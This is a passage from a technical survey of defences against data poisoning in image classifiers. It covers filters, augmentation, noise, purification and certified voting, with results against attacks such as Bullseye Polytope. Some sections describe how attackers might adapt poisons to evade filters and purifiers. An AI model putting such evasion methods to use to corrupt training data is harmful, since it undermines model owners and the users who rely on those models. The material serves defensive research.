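Suppose five poisons labelled "ship" sit close together around a frog, with clean frogs just beyond them. Each poison's four nearest neighbours are the other poisons. With $k=3$, all three votes are for "ship", so the filter keeps the poison. With $k=8$, the vote is tied at four each, and the filter still keeps it. With $k=9$, "frog" wins by five votes to four and the filter deletes the poison.

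By the same count, $n$ clustered poisons are outvoted once $k$ reaches $2n-1$, if enough clean frogs are nearby. Peri and colleagues suggest a $k$ of more than $2n$. They recommend setting $k$ to between one and two times the size of the largest class, since a defender does not know $n$.

With $k=50$, the filter stopped all 102 Convex Polytope (CP) attacks. It deleted all 510 poisons, along with 4.3% of the clean images. Against feature collision, it deleted 799 of 800 poisons and 0.6% of the clean images.

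The vote works less well if the target's class is rare. When the training set had fewer than about 70% as many frog images as images of every other class, some attacks succeeded. Peri and colleagues restored almost perfect protection by copying the frog images until the classes were equal in size.

Aghakhani and colleagues ran the same filter against BP and CP in their ship and frog experiment, with frozen extractors:

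| Neighbours ($k$) | BP, 5 poisons | CP, 5 poisons | BP, 10 poisons | CP, 10 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 42.5% | 37.25% | 57.75% | 51.25% |
| 1 | 20.5% | 6.75% | 49.25% | 14% |
| 2 | 24.75% | 8% | 51.75% | 21.25% |
| 4 | 14.75% | 2.5% | 46.75% | 12.5% |
| 8 | 1.25% | 0% | 31.25% | 3.25% |
| 10 | 0% | 0.25% | 26.5% | 2.25% |
| 18 | 0% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
| 22 | 0% | 0% | 0.25% | 0% |

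BP resists small values of $k$ much better than CP, because more of its poisons have another ship as their nearest neighbour. The count above predicts fairly well where BP's resistance ends, at $k=9$ for five poisons and $k=19$ for ten. Checking two neighbours protects the victim less well than checking one, probably because one ship and one frog tie.

To stop BP, the victim had to delete about 21 clean images out of 500, whether there were five poisons or ten. Aghakhani and colleagues consider this imprecise because most of the deleted images were harmless.

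### Distance from the centre of the class

Peri and colleagues also tested an older idea, the *centroid filter*. It computes the average feature vector of each class,

$$c_\ell=\frac{1}{s_\ell}\sum_{i:\,y_i=\ell}\phi(x_i)$$

where $s_\ell$ is the number of images in class $\ell$, and deletes a fixed fraction μ of each class, starting with the images furthest from the average. It caught 509 of the 510 CP poisons but also deleted 9.1% of the clean images.

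In Aghakhani and colleagues' experiment, the filter with μ = 0.1 deleted five images from each of the ten classes. When the training data contained five BP poisons, nearly all the ship images it deleted were poisons, and the attack's success rate fell from 42.5% to 0.25%. The 45 images it deleted from the other nine classes were clean.

With ten poisons, BP had a success rate of 37.5% at the same setting. The filter deleted five ships, all of them poisons, but left the other five poisons in the training data. Catching almost all ten required a μ of 0.2, which also deleted 90 clean images.

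When 25 of the 50 ships are poisons, ranking them by distance from the class centroid no longer reliably identifies the poisons. Let $D$ be the distance between the average clean ship and the average poison, and let $p$ be the poisons' share of the class. The centroid is then $pD$ from the average clean ship and $(1-p)D$ from the average poison. With five poisons, these distances are $0.1D$ and $0.9D$, so the poisons stand out. With 25, both are $0.5D$, and the filter deletes whichever group is more spread out.

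In that test, deleting 40% of the training set lowered BP's success rate only from 75% to 70%. Aghakhani and colleagues point out that deleting clean images also gives the surviving poisons more influence.

The neighbour vote works better against 25 poisons. It found all of them once $k$ reached about 50, because the 50 clean frogs still outnumbered them. When Aghakhani and colleagues used fewer clean frogs than poisons, the vote missed most of the poisons.

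### Targets that belong to no class

An attacker may want the model to accept an object it was never trained to recognise. Aghakhani and colleagues tested this by trying to make a model with no flower class classify ten photographs of flowers as ships. With 25 poisons and the filter set to $k=50$, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time, although the same filter fully protected frogs.

The difference comes from the flower's neighbours. A poison near a frog has dozens of frogs around it, all voting for the same class. A poison near a flower may have 24 other poisons, labelled "ship", among its 50 neighbours, while the remaining 26 are a mixture of classes such as birds, frogs and deer. None of those classes gets more than 24 votes, so "ship" wins without a majority.

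A larger $k$ eventually brings in enough images of one other class to outvote the poisons. Fully stopping the attack took more than 150 neighbours and meant removing 45 clean images, about twice as many as with a frog.

### Images that stand alone during training

Both of these filters run once, before training. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* proposes EPIC, which deletes images during training and compares their gradients instead of their feature vectors. As in gradient matching, a successful poison's gradient has to point in roughly the same direction as the mislabelled target's.

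According to the paper, such poisons become isolated during training. Each starts from a different photograph, and its gradient moves towards the target's along its own path, so for part of training its gradient resembles neither those of the clean ship images nor those of the other poisons. Poisons that fail to imitate the target stay among the clean ship images and do little harm.

After a few ordinary epochs, EPIC repeats these steps at regular intervals:

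1. Compute a gradient for every image, using only the network's last layer to save time.
2. In each class, choose a set of *medoids*, images whose gradients best represent the rest. The medoids make up 10% to 30% of the data.
3. Assign every image to its nearest medoid.
4. Delete any medoid that represents only itself, and continue training.

For example, suppose four ship images have gradients of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 5 on a single scale, and EPIC chooses two medoids. It picks 0.1, which represents the first three images, and 5, which represents only itself, so it deletes the image at 5.

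When the extractor was frozen and known to the attacker, EPIC lowered BP's success rate from 86% to 1% over 100 cases without reducing accuracy. When the victim retrained the extractor, EPIC lowered the rate from 80% to 0% over 20 cases. For networks trained from scratch on TinyImageNet, it lowered the rate from 40% to 0% over ten cases, but accuracy fell from 61.8% to 57.5%.

### Finding clean images instead of poisons

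Many defences need a small set of images that the defender knows to be clean, and a single poisoned image in that set can make these defences fail. Zeng and colleagues tested a detector that uses 100 clean images for reference and normally catches 99.95% of the poisons from a simple backdoor attack. When they put one poison into the reference set, the detector caught only 3.11%.

Their method, Meta-Sift, tries to select such a set from the poisoned data. It assumes that a model trained only on clean images will do badly on poisons, so it looks for the split of the data that makes this failure as large as possible:

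$$\max_{B}\ \sum_{z\notin B}\mathcal{L}(\theta^*(B),z)\quad\text{where}\quad \theta^*(B)=\arg\min_{\theta}\sum_{z\in B}\mathcal{L}(\theta,z)$$

Here $B$ is the part used for training and $\theta^*(B)$ are the resulting model parameters. Trying every split is impossible, so Meta-Sift gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights by gradient descent. It does this with several separately trained models and randomly altered copies of the images, then keeps the images with the highest average weights in each class.

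In Zeng and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the 1,000 images Meta-Sift chose contained no poisons from any of 12 attacks, which included feature collision but not CP or BP. Meta-Sift assumes that poisons make up less than half of each class. When they made up exactly half, its selection contained about 39% as many feature-collision poisons as a random selection would. The TinyImageNet benchmark poisons half of a class, so this assumption does not hold there.

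Meta-Sift supplies other defences with clean examples, but its selection is too small to train a good classifier on.

### Starting from a few known poisons

The filter in *SAGE* also needs a reference set, but one that contains both clean images and known poisons. For CIFAR-10, it uses 22 expert-verified images from the poisoned training set: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisons. With known poisons as examples, the filter does not have to flag every unusual image.

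The filter needs a feature space in which similar images lie close together. SAGE trains its own feature extractor for this on CIFAR-100. Each training step imitates the later task by giving the extractor some labeled images and having it label others by their similarity to these. Training takes about half an hour, and the defender can then reuse the extractor on other datasets.

To judge a new image $i$, the filter compares its feature vector with that of every verified image $j$. The similarity $s_{ij}$ is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The image's score is a weighted vote:

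$$\hat g_i=\frac{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}\,g_j}{\sum_j e^{\tau s_{ij}}}$$

where $g_j$ is 1 for a known poison and 0 for a clean image. The constant τ, which the extractor learns in training, controls how strongly the closest images dominate the vote. The filter deletes an image if its score is 0.5 or more.

Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.9 to both known poisons, 0.7 to the two clean ships and 0.3 to the other 18 clean images. With τ = 13, the score is about 0.93 and the filter deletes the image. With τ = 3.5, the 18 distant images count for more, so the score is 0.38 and the filter keeps it. The paper's appendix gives roughly these two values for what appears to be the same extractor design, so it is unclear which the main experiments used.

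#### How the filters compare

*SAGE* tests four of these filters under the benchmark's settings, using 20 poisoned datasets per attack. The CIFAR-10 results below are for BP with a frozen, known extractor, 50,000 training images, 500 poisons and a limit of 8 steps.

| CIFAR-10 | BP's success rate | Poisons deleted (of 500) | Clean images deleted | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100% | – | – | 94.6% |
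| SAGE | 0% | 500 | 347 | 93.7% |
| EPIC | 10% | 448 | 8,794 | 94.7% |
| Deep k-NN | 20% | 65 | 187 | 94.7% |
| Meta-Sift | 25% | 70 | 931 | 91.6% |

SAGE also stopped every BP attack at limits of 16 and 22 steps. Deep k-NN did so at 16 steps and EPIC at 22.

On TinyImageNet, the victim trained from scratch on 100,000 images:

| TinyImageNet | BP's success rate | Poisons deleted (of 250) | Clean images deleted | Test accuracy |
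|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 30% | – | – | 61.5% |
| SAGE | 10% | 126 | 61 | 61.7% |
| Deep k-NN | 20% | 78 | 143 | 55.8% |
| EPIC | 30% | 87 | 39,949 | 55.7% |
| Meta-Sift | 50% | 3 | 997 | 58.7% |

With SAGE, successes here fell from six in 20 to two, which could be chance. Meta-Sift deleted almost no poisons, and BP then succeeded ten times, which gives an idea of how much these rates can vary. EPIC's failure to help contradicts its own paper, where BP's success rate fell to 0%, but that test covered only ten cases.

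The comparison puts Meta-Sift at a disadvantage because it was built to find 1,000 clean images. *SAGE* uses Meta-Sift's ranking in reverse and deletes the 1,000 lowest-ranked images. These images are not necessarily poisons, and on TinyImageNet this removed about as many poisons as deleting 1,000 images at random would.

Deep k-NN did far worse than in the earlier tests, although its $k$ was 5,000 on CIFAR-10, ten times the number of poisons. A large $k$ keeps the poisons from outvoting the clean images around them, but this only helps if those clean images belong to the target's class. With a limit of 8 steps, most poisons probably stay so close to clean images of their own class that the vote matches their label and the filter keeps them. When the limit rose to 22 steps, the filter caught 219 poisons instead of 65, which fits this explanation.

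SAGE caught all the poisons using an extractor the attacker had not seen, even though BP's poisons rarely fool such extractors. Detection requires only that the poisons resemble one another more than they resemble clean images, whereas they must surround the target in a model's feature space to fool it.

#### Where the known poisons come from

SAGE has an advantage over the other filters because it uses information they do not have. With 1% of the images poisoned, a perfect inspector would need to check about 200 random images to find two poisons. An inspector as unreliable as Zeng and colleagues' annotators would need to check about 1,400, and would wrongly flag about 130 clean images.

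*SAGE* therefore relies on slow, expert examination or on evidence from an investigation after an attack. In the second case, the filter can protect only the next model. The experiments also assume that every verdict on the 22 images is correct, and do not test what happens if a poison is mistaken for a clean example.

The choice of clean examples matters too. When the researchers picked them at random instead of taking two from each class, the filter needed about five known poisons to find most of the others, and it deleted between 1,500 and 2,200 clean images.

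### Why an attack can fail while most of its poisons remain

On CIFAR-10, Deep k-NN deleted only 13% of BP's poisons, yet the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 20%. Peri and colleagues saw a similar effect when they deleted images at random as a control. This removed 47 of 510 CP poisons, but a third of the previously successful attacks failed. Deleting a tenth of the images at random removes at least one poison from about 40% of five-poison sets, so losing a single poison must often have been enough to stop an attack, unless retraining alone made some of the attacks fail.

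A linear classifier can produce this effect because the target's label depends on which class has the higher total score. Suppose 500 poisons each add 1 to the target's "ship" score, and the clean images together add 470 to its "frog" score, so "ship" leads by 30. If a filter deletes 65 poisons, the attack fails even though 435 remain, because "frog" now leads by 35. Real training also adjusts each image's influence, so the change may be less abrupt.

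*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* measured how many poisons an attack needs by searching for the smallest group that could still succeed. For BP with a frozen extractor, that group was about 90% of 500 poisons, so removing more than about 50 would stop the attack. For gradient matching against networks trained from scratch, the group was 8%, or 40 poisons, so a filter could delete hundreds of the others without stopping the attack.

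EPIC's result in the CIFAR-10 comparison does not fit this account well. It deleted 448 poisons, far more than Deep k-NN, yet two of the 20 attacks still succeeded, possibly because EPIC deletes poisons gradually and some influence the network before being removed.

The accuracy figures are another reason for caution. On TinyImageNet, Deep k-NN deleted only 220 training images (0.2%), but accuracy fell by almost six points. EPIC deleted 40% and ended up with nearly the same accuracy. Losing 220 images should hardly affect accuracy, so the filtered networks may have been trained differently from the unfiltered ones. If so, that difference could also have weakened the attack, since training changes such as augmentation can do so without deleting any images.

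### Attackers who know about the filter

None of these papers tests its filter against a version of BP modified to evade it. Aghakhani and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know about the filter, though they suggest two ways to beat one. Extra poisons placed beside the existing ones could win the neighbour vote, and in a small class they could pull the centroid towards themselves. Similar methods have worked before, according to *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, which cites a 2018 study by Koh and colleagues on attacks that evade older filters.

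If the feature vectors of BP's poisons average to the target's, then the poisons' average on any linear score equals the target's score. On a score that measures how frog-like an image is, at least one poison must therefore be at least as frog-like as the target, so the attacker cannot keep all the poisons looking like ships. But that poison can still be far from every frog in other directions, so a neighbour vote might miss it.

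The EPIC paper argues that its defense is resistant but does not test this experimentally. To survive, the effective poisons would have to form groups with similar gradients throughout training, which the paper considers impractical to arrange. It leaves open whether an attacker could get the same result by choosing the right base images.

Zeng and colleagues tested Meta-Sift against attacks adapted to it, using label flipping and two backdoors. In one test, they altered the poisons until a model trained on clean data fitted them almost perfectly. In another, they altered them until Meta-Sift's trained models ranked them above clean images. Meta-Sift then trained new models on the altered data, and the 1,000 images it chose still contained no poisons.

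However, the alterations had reduced the success rate of Narcissus, the only clean-label attack in the test, from 100% to below 10% both times. The result is more convincing for the other backdoor, BadNets, which still succeeded about 90% of the time but relies on wrong labels.

*SAGE* discusses adapted attacks but does not run any. Its attacker does not know which images the expert will verify, and may not have the extractor's weights. The paper suggests that the attacker could instead make the poisons less alike, so that two known poisons reveal little about the rest. BP seems well suited to this because its loss does not depend on how far apart the poisons are. Spreading them out might weaken the attack, but the experiment to measure by how much is still future work.

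## Can training be changed so that the poisons have no effect?

Some defences keep every training image but alter the images or the way the network learns from them. One of the most effective defences passes each image through a generative model before training. When the victim retrained the feature extractor, this lowered Bullseye Polytope's (BP) success rate from 46% to 0% with no loss of clean accuracy. When the victim froze an extractor that the attacker knew, BP still succeeded at least 6% of the time and accuracy fell by at least five percentage points. The attackers in these tests had not prepared for the defence.

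### Why poisons are fragile

A poison has to reach a particular place in feature space while changing each pixel by only a few brightness steps. In *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022) argue that this makes the poison sensitive to any further change. They varied the pixels of a training image in two random directions and plotted how closely its gradient matched the one the attacker wanted. Good matches lay in small valleys of the plot, and some images had none nearby. The network's output also varied widely near the poisons.

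These valleys matter because random noise would hardly affect a poison if the network were close to linear around it. Suppose a score adds up the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, each multiplied by 1 or −1. An attacker who moves every value by 8 steps in the right direction raises the score by 24,576. Random noise twice as large, which moves every value 16 steps up or down, typically changes the score by only $16\sqrt{3072}\approx 887$, because most of it cancels out. Compression and purification depend less on the valleys, because they try to remove the attacker's changes instead of adding noise to them.

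### Mixing images together

Ordinary flips and crops already weaken some attacks. Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues (2020), in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff*, tested stronger kinds of augmentation. One of them, *mixup*, averages two random training images and their labels:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j$$

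The weight λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If λ is 0.7, the network might train on a blend of 70% ship and 30% frog, with the label "70% ship, 30% frog". Training on blends tends to make predictions change gradually from one image to another, so the decision boundary is less able to bend around a single frog. In this example, blending also shrinks a 16-step change in the ship's pixels to about 11 steps.

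*Cutout* blanks out a random rectangle of an image. *CutMix* fills the rectangle with part of another image and mixes the labels in proportion to area. *MaxUp* makes several altered copies of an image and trains on the copy with the highest loss.

Borgnia's team tested these methods against gradient matching on networks trained from scratch, but not against BP. The attacker altered 1% of the CIFAR-10 images, changing each pixel by up to 16 steps. In the adapted attack, the attacker crafted the poisons on a network trained with the same defence as the victim's network. Each figure is an average over 20 runs.

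| Defence | Ordinary attack | Adapted attack | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flips and crops only | 90% | 90% | 92.1% |
| Mixup, two images | 45% | 72% | 91.5% |
| Mixup, four images | 5% | 55% | 87.5% |
| CutMix | 75% | 60% | 91.6% |
| Cutout | 60% | 81% | 91.6% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 5% | 20% | 86.1% |
| Clipped gradients, noise 0.01 | 77% | 86% | 91.3% |
| Clipped gradients, noise 0.05 | 1% | 40% | 81.6% |

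There is a trade-off between protection and accuracy, despite the paper's title. The adapted attack succeeded at least 60% of the time against every defence that kept accuracy within a point of the baseline. MaxUp protected best against that attack but lowered accuracy by six points.

Borgnia and colleagues suggest that CutMix held up better than two-image mixup against the adapted attack because it removes part of the perturbation, and the attacker cannot predict which part. A mixup image still contains the whole perturbation, only fainter. CutMix also works well against backdoors that use a visible patch, since it can cut the patch apart. When every image in one class carried the patch, CutMix reduced the backdoor's success rate from 100% to 36%. In the harshest test in *DP-InstaHide* (2021), it reduced the rate from 98.3% to 14.1%.

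### Limiting each image's influence

The last two rows of the table show a defence that changes the gradients instead of the images. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2020) found that poisons produce gradients that are much larger than those from clean images and point in different directions. It proposes *gradient shaping*, which limits both differences.

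They tested the idea with DP-SGD, a version of stochastic gradient descent designed to stop a model from revealing its training data. For a batch of $B$ images with gradients $g_i$, the algorithm replaces the average gradient with

$$\tilde g=\frac{1}{B}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{B}g_i\,\min\Big\{1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\Big\}+\sigma C z\right)$$

where $C$ is the longest gradient it allows, $z$ is random noise and σ sets how much noise it adds. Suppose clean images have gradients of length 1, a poison has one of length 5, and $C$ is 1. Clipping reduces the poison's pull to that of an ordinary image, and the noise then partly hides its direction.

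An attacker can make up for clipping by using more poisons. Hong and colleagues found that gradient shaping weakened targeted attacks that used a single poison, but only made attacks with several poisons harder. BP relies on the average of several poisons, and clipping doesn't change the direction of any poison's gradient.

Adding enough noise to stop an attack also makes the model much less accurate. In Borgnia's test, the higher noise level lowered accuracy by more than ten points, and the adapted attack still succeeded 40% of the time. In a similar test by Liu and colleagues, DP-SGD reduced gradient matching's success rate from 75% to 5% but also lowered accuracy from 93.5% to 75.7%. Neither test included BP.

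### Training against home-made poisons

A standard way to protect a network from adversarial examples is to train it on them. *What Doesn't Kill You Makes You Robust(er)* (2021), by a team that included several of gradient matching's inventors, applies this idea to poisoning. During training, the defender crafts poisons against some of the training images and adds them to the batches. The network then learns to classify images correctly even when poisons are pushing it towards a mistake.

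Liu and colleagues compared three strengths of this defence in 20 gradient-matching attacks on networks trained from scratch:

| Defence | Attack success | Clean accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 93.5% | – |
| Home-made poisons, weakest setting | 15% | 93.3% | 2 h 39 min |
| Home-made poisons, middle setting | 10% | 92.8% | 3 h 41 min |
| Home-made poisons, strongest setting | 0% | 91.3% | 4 h 30 min |
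| Ordinary adversarial training | 60% | 92.0% | 2 h 37 min |
| Friendly Noise with random noise | 0% | 91.5% | 37 min |

The weakest setting stopped most attacks with almost no loss of accuracy, so the main drawback is time. The defence crafts poisons throughout training, which made it at least four times as slow as Friendly Noise, Liu and colleagues' own defence. This comparison did not include BP either.

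### Adding noise that the network can tolerate

Friendly Noise alters each image as much as possible without changing what the network predicts. After a few epochs of ordinary training, the defender solves this problem for every image:

$$\nu_i=\arg\min_{\|\nu\|_\infty\le\zeta}\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(f(x_i+\nu)\,\|\,f(x_i)\big)-\lambda\|\nu\|_2$$

$f$ gives the network's probability for each class, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the noise ν changes those probabilities. The last term, weighted by λ, favors larger noise. ζ limits the change to any pixel, usually to 16 steps. In practice, the noise is strongest in parts of the image where the network's prediction is least sensitive to it.

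The defender computes this noise once per image, then adds fresh random noise every time the network sees the image. The two kinds of noise together stopped all 20 gradient-matching attacks and lowered accuracy by two points. The optimised noise may not be necessary, because uniform random noise alone, of up to 32 steps, also stopped every attack and gave an accuracy of 91.6%, compared with 91.5% for the combined defence. Two other types of random noise lowered accuracy by about four points.

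Friendly Noise worked less well against BP. With a frozen extractor, it lowered BP's success rate from 100% to 35%, and accuracy fell from 92.1% to 79.4%. The results for feature collision were similar. Accuracy may have fallen because a frozen extractor, unlike a network trained from scratch, cannot learn to cope with noisy images.

An attacker would not have to try every pattern of random noise to adapt to it. Liu and colleagues argue that attackers can't realistically adapt because there are $2^p$ possible patterns if each of $p$ pixels can move up or down. But BP already averages over random dropout patterns, and gradient matching crafts poisons that survive random crops by sampling a few crops at a time.

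They also tested a version of Sleeper Agent, a clean-label backdoor attack, adapted to include both kinds of noise when crafting its poisons. Its success rate against the defence rose from 21.5% to 30.5%, compared with 83.5% when there was no defence. Each defended figure is uncertain by eight to ten points, so the rise could be due to chance. Even if the rise is real, the adapted attack still failed most of the time against the defence. The researchers did not adapt BP this way.

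### Purifying the images

A generative model learns what natural images look like, so it can replace unusual fine detail with something more typical. Bhat, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *PureGen*, tested two models that do this. Their *energy-based model* gives every image a number, its energy $E(x)$, which is lower for more natural images. Poisons tend to have higher energy than clean images. The defender repeatedly nudges each training image towards lower energy and adds a little random noise $z$:

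$$x\leftarrow x-s\,\nabla E(x)+\sqrt{2s}\,z$$

where $s$ is the step size.

This process must be stopped in time. *PureEBM* (Pooladzandi, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) explains that if the process runs long enough, nothing of the original image remains, not even its subject. After a few hundred steps, however, a picture of a horse still shows a horse, although some of its details have changed.

For example, if each step removed 5% of the attacker's perturbation but only 0.1% of the features that distinguish this horse, then, ignoring the random noise, less than 0.05% of the perturbation and 86% of the features would remain after 150 steps. After 1,000 steps, only 37% of the features would remain. In Bhat and colleagues' measurements, a purified poison became closer to its clean original than to the poisoned version after about 150 steps.

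Their other purifier is a *diffusion model*, which adds noise to an image and then removes it in small steps. The noise drowns out the perturbation, and the model fills in plausible detail. Diffusion models normally learn to create images from pure noise over 1,000 steps. Bhat and colleagues trained theirs on only the first 250, which made it worse at generating images but better at purifying them.

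The victim purifies the training set once and then trains as usual. Purifying CIFAR-10 on a TPU, a specialised machine-learning chip, took about 15 minutes with the energy-based model and 70 minutes with the diffusion model. These times don't include training the purifiers.

*PUREVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) uses a faster method that needs only one pass per image. A network converts the image into an 8 by 8 grid of vectors, replaces each vector with the nearest of 512 standard ones, and rebuilds the image from those. If the standard values were 0, 1 and 2, for example, 1.2 and 1.3 would both become 1, so a perturbation that changed 1.2 to 1.3 would vanish. The method also purifies test images before classification.

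### Results against Bullseye Polytope

The table gives BP's success rate followed by clean accuracy. The victims were all ResNet-18 networks.

| Defence | Retrained extractor | Frozen extractor, unknown to attacker | Frozen extractor, known to attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46% / 89.8% | 93.8% / 83.6% | 98% / 70.1% |
| Friendly Noise | 8% / 87.8% | 33.3% / 85.2% | 19% / 60.9% |
| JPEG compression | 0% / 90.4% | 0% / 92.4% | 8% / 50.4% |
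| Energy-based purifier | 0% / 87.5% | 0% / 92.4% | 6% / 65.0% |
| Diffusion purifier | 0% / 91.5% | 0% / 93.8% | 9% / 54.5% |
| Nearest-vector purifier | 0% / 91.4% | not tested | not tested |

The tests with retrained and unknown extractors used poisons supplied by Aghakhani and colleagues, while those with a known extractor used Schwarzschild and colleagues' white-box poisons. For the retrained extractor, Bhat and colleagues report a poison fraction of 10% in their results table but 1% in their appendix. That test had 50 targets, so the true success rate could be a few percent even if the measured rate is 0%.

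When the attacker did not know the frozen extractor, purification raised accuracy by about ten points. The attacker had altered 50 of the 500 training images, as many as each class contains. If the poison class had no clean images left, the undefended classifier probably learned to recognise that class poorly, and purification largely fixed this.

JPEG compression succeeds even though it involves no learning. It describes each small block of an image as a combination of coarse and fine patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern, which erases much of the faint, fine detail. Bhat and colleagues tried four quality settings and chose which to report after seeing the results, so the results in the table are favourable to JPEG.

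JPEG compression did much worse when the attacker knew the frozen extractor. The strongest compression reduced BP's success rate to 8% but lowered accuracy by almost 20 points. The lightest lowered accuracy by 12 points, and BP still succeeded 51% of the time. The energy-based purifier did better on both measures, reducing BP's success rate to 6% and lowering accuracy by about five points.

The purifier does not need to train on the victim's images. Pooladzandi and colleagues trained energy-based models on three different collections, one of which shared no images with the victim's. BP's success rates were the same with all three, and accuracy differed by less than 1.5 points. In tests with a backdoor attack, purifiers usually still worked even when every image in their own training set carried a trigger.

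Branch and colleagues report that the nearest-vector purifier rebuilds images almost exactly, with a typical error of less than about 2.6 brightness steps per pixel. This is hard to accept, because the purifier rebuilds each image using 64 choices from a list of 512 vectors. Those choices hold only 72 bytes of information, which seems too little for such accurate copies when an uncompressed CIFAR-10 image takes up 3,072 bytes.

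### Attackers who prepare for purification

An attacker who expects the victim to purify the images could craft poisons that work after purification. For BP with one substitute network, the objective would become

$$\min_{\text{poisons}}\ \Big\|t-\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\mathbb{E}\,\phi\big(\Psi(x_p^{(j)})\big)\Big\|^2$$

where Ψ is the purifier and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over its random noise. The attacker could estimate this average from several runs, as BP already does with multi-draw dropout. It would be expensive, since each update would require gradients through hundreds of purification steps. It might also fail, because a perturbation small enough to stay within the budget may not survive purification in a useful form.

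The nearest-vector purifier poses a different obstacle to attackers because its rounding step has no useful gradient. A small change to the input usually leaves the output unchanged. Attackers can get around this by ignoring the rounding when they compute gradients. Borgnia and colleagues used a similar shortcut to adapt gradient matching to DP-SGD, and the attack's success rate at the higher noise level rose from 1% to 40%.

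Branch and colleagues write that attackers "cannot bypass" the rounding, but they report no attempt to do so. Rounding erases a perturbation only if the nearest standard vector stays the same. If the standard values are 0, 1 and 2, moving from 1.49 to 1.51 changes the rounded result from 1 to 2, so an attacker could look for places where a tiny change has a large effect.

Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that better defences may lead to stronger poisons. They expect purification to be harder to overcome than earlier methods, but report no test against poisons crafted through their purifiers. *ECLIPSE* (2024) reports that a diffusion purifier held up in such a test, but the poisons were indiscriminate, so the result may not apply to attacks on a single image.

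### The best trade-off so far

The best defense depends on how the victim trains and what the attacker knows. When the victim retrained the extractor, the diffusion and nearest-vector purifiers both reduced BP's success to 0%, with an accuracy of about 91.5%. JPEG compression also reduced it to 0%, with accuracy about one percentage point lower, so it is a sensible first choice for a defender who doesn't already have a purifier.

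A frozen public extractor is harder to protect because the attacker can use the same one. In this setting, the energy-based purifier has the best published result among defences that keep every image. The filter in *SAGE* did better in a similar white-box test, but it needs a few known poisons. No one appears to have compared the two on the same poisoned data.

For networks trained from scratch, the purification papers test gradient matching instead of BP. The energy-based purifier lowered the attack's success rate from 44% to 1%, and accuracy fell from 94.8% to 93.0%. JPEG compression at a moderate quality setting did nearly as well, with a 2% success rate and 92.7% accuracy.

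All of these figures describe attackers who did not expect the defence. When Borgnia and colleagues tested attackers who did, MaxUp was the best defence, but gradient matching still succeeded 20% of the time and the model's accuracy was 86%. There appears to be no published test of a BP attack adapted to augmentation, Friendly Noise or purification.

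## Can a defence be proved to hold?

A defence can be proved to hold, but so far only against a few poisons. On CIFAR-10, the standard method guarantees about half of its predictions against an attacker who alters four training images, and its classifier is only 70% accurate. The benchmark's attacks on networks trained from scratch altered 500 images.

The filters and training methods described so far stopped known attacks, but a new attack might get past them. A *certificate* is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a particular prediction. It usually guarantees that an image will keep its predicted label if at most $r$ training images change. A certified prediction can still be wrong, so researchers report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and for which the guarantee holds at a given $r$. This measure assumes that the attacker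 can choose a different set of up to $r$ changes for each test image, which suits targeted attacks.

### Voting among separately trained networks

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, obtain certificates by limiting how many networks any one poison can reach. Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA) works like this:

1. Add up the pixel values of each training image, divide by $k$, and use the remainder to assign the image to one of $k$ parts.
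2. Train a separate network on each part.
3. Let every network vote on the test image, and output the class with the most votes. If two classes tie, the one that comes first in the dataset's numbering wins.

An image's part depends only on the image itself, so inserting or removing one image changes only one part. The other $k-1$ networks stay exactly the same, which Levine and Feizi ensure by sorting the images in each part and fixing the random seeds before training.

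A poisoned network can at worst take one vote from the winning class and give it to a rival, which narrows the gap by two. If $n_c$ is the number of votes for the winner $c$, the prediction is safe against

$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_c-\max_{c'\neq c}\big(n_{c'}+\mathbf{1}\{c'<c\}\big)}{2}\right\rfloor$$

insertions or removals. The indicator adds one vote to any rival that would win a tie.

Suppose 31 of 50 networks vote "frog", 12 vote "ship" and the other seven are split among several classes. Frog comes before ship in CIFAR-10's numbering, so it wins ties, and $r=\lfloor (31-12)/2\rfloor=9$. After nine changes the vote could be 22 to 21, and frog would still win, but a tenth could make it 21 to 22.

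Altering an image counts as two changes because it removes the original and inserts a new version that may land in a different part. The frog's label is therefore safe from up to nine added poisons, but only up to four altered ones.

The table gives the number of changes that at least half of the test images can withstand. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and GTSRB contains German traffic signs in 43 classes.

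| Dataset | Networks | Average accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| GTSRB | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| GTSRB | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | – |

Since $r$ cannot exceed $k/2$, large certificates need many networks, and each then gets less training data. The method does well on MNIST because fifty images are enough to train a fairly good digit classifier. On CIFAR-10, a network trained on 1,000 photographs is right only 56% of the time. Voting raises this to 70%, while an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on all the data reaches about 95%. Some of that gap comes from the older architecture that Levine and Feizi used. Computing time is a smaller problem,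 since training all 50 networks takes about 75 minutes on one GPU.

### Getting more out of the votes

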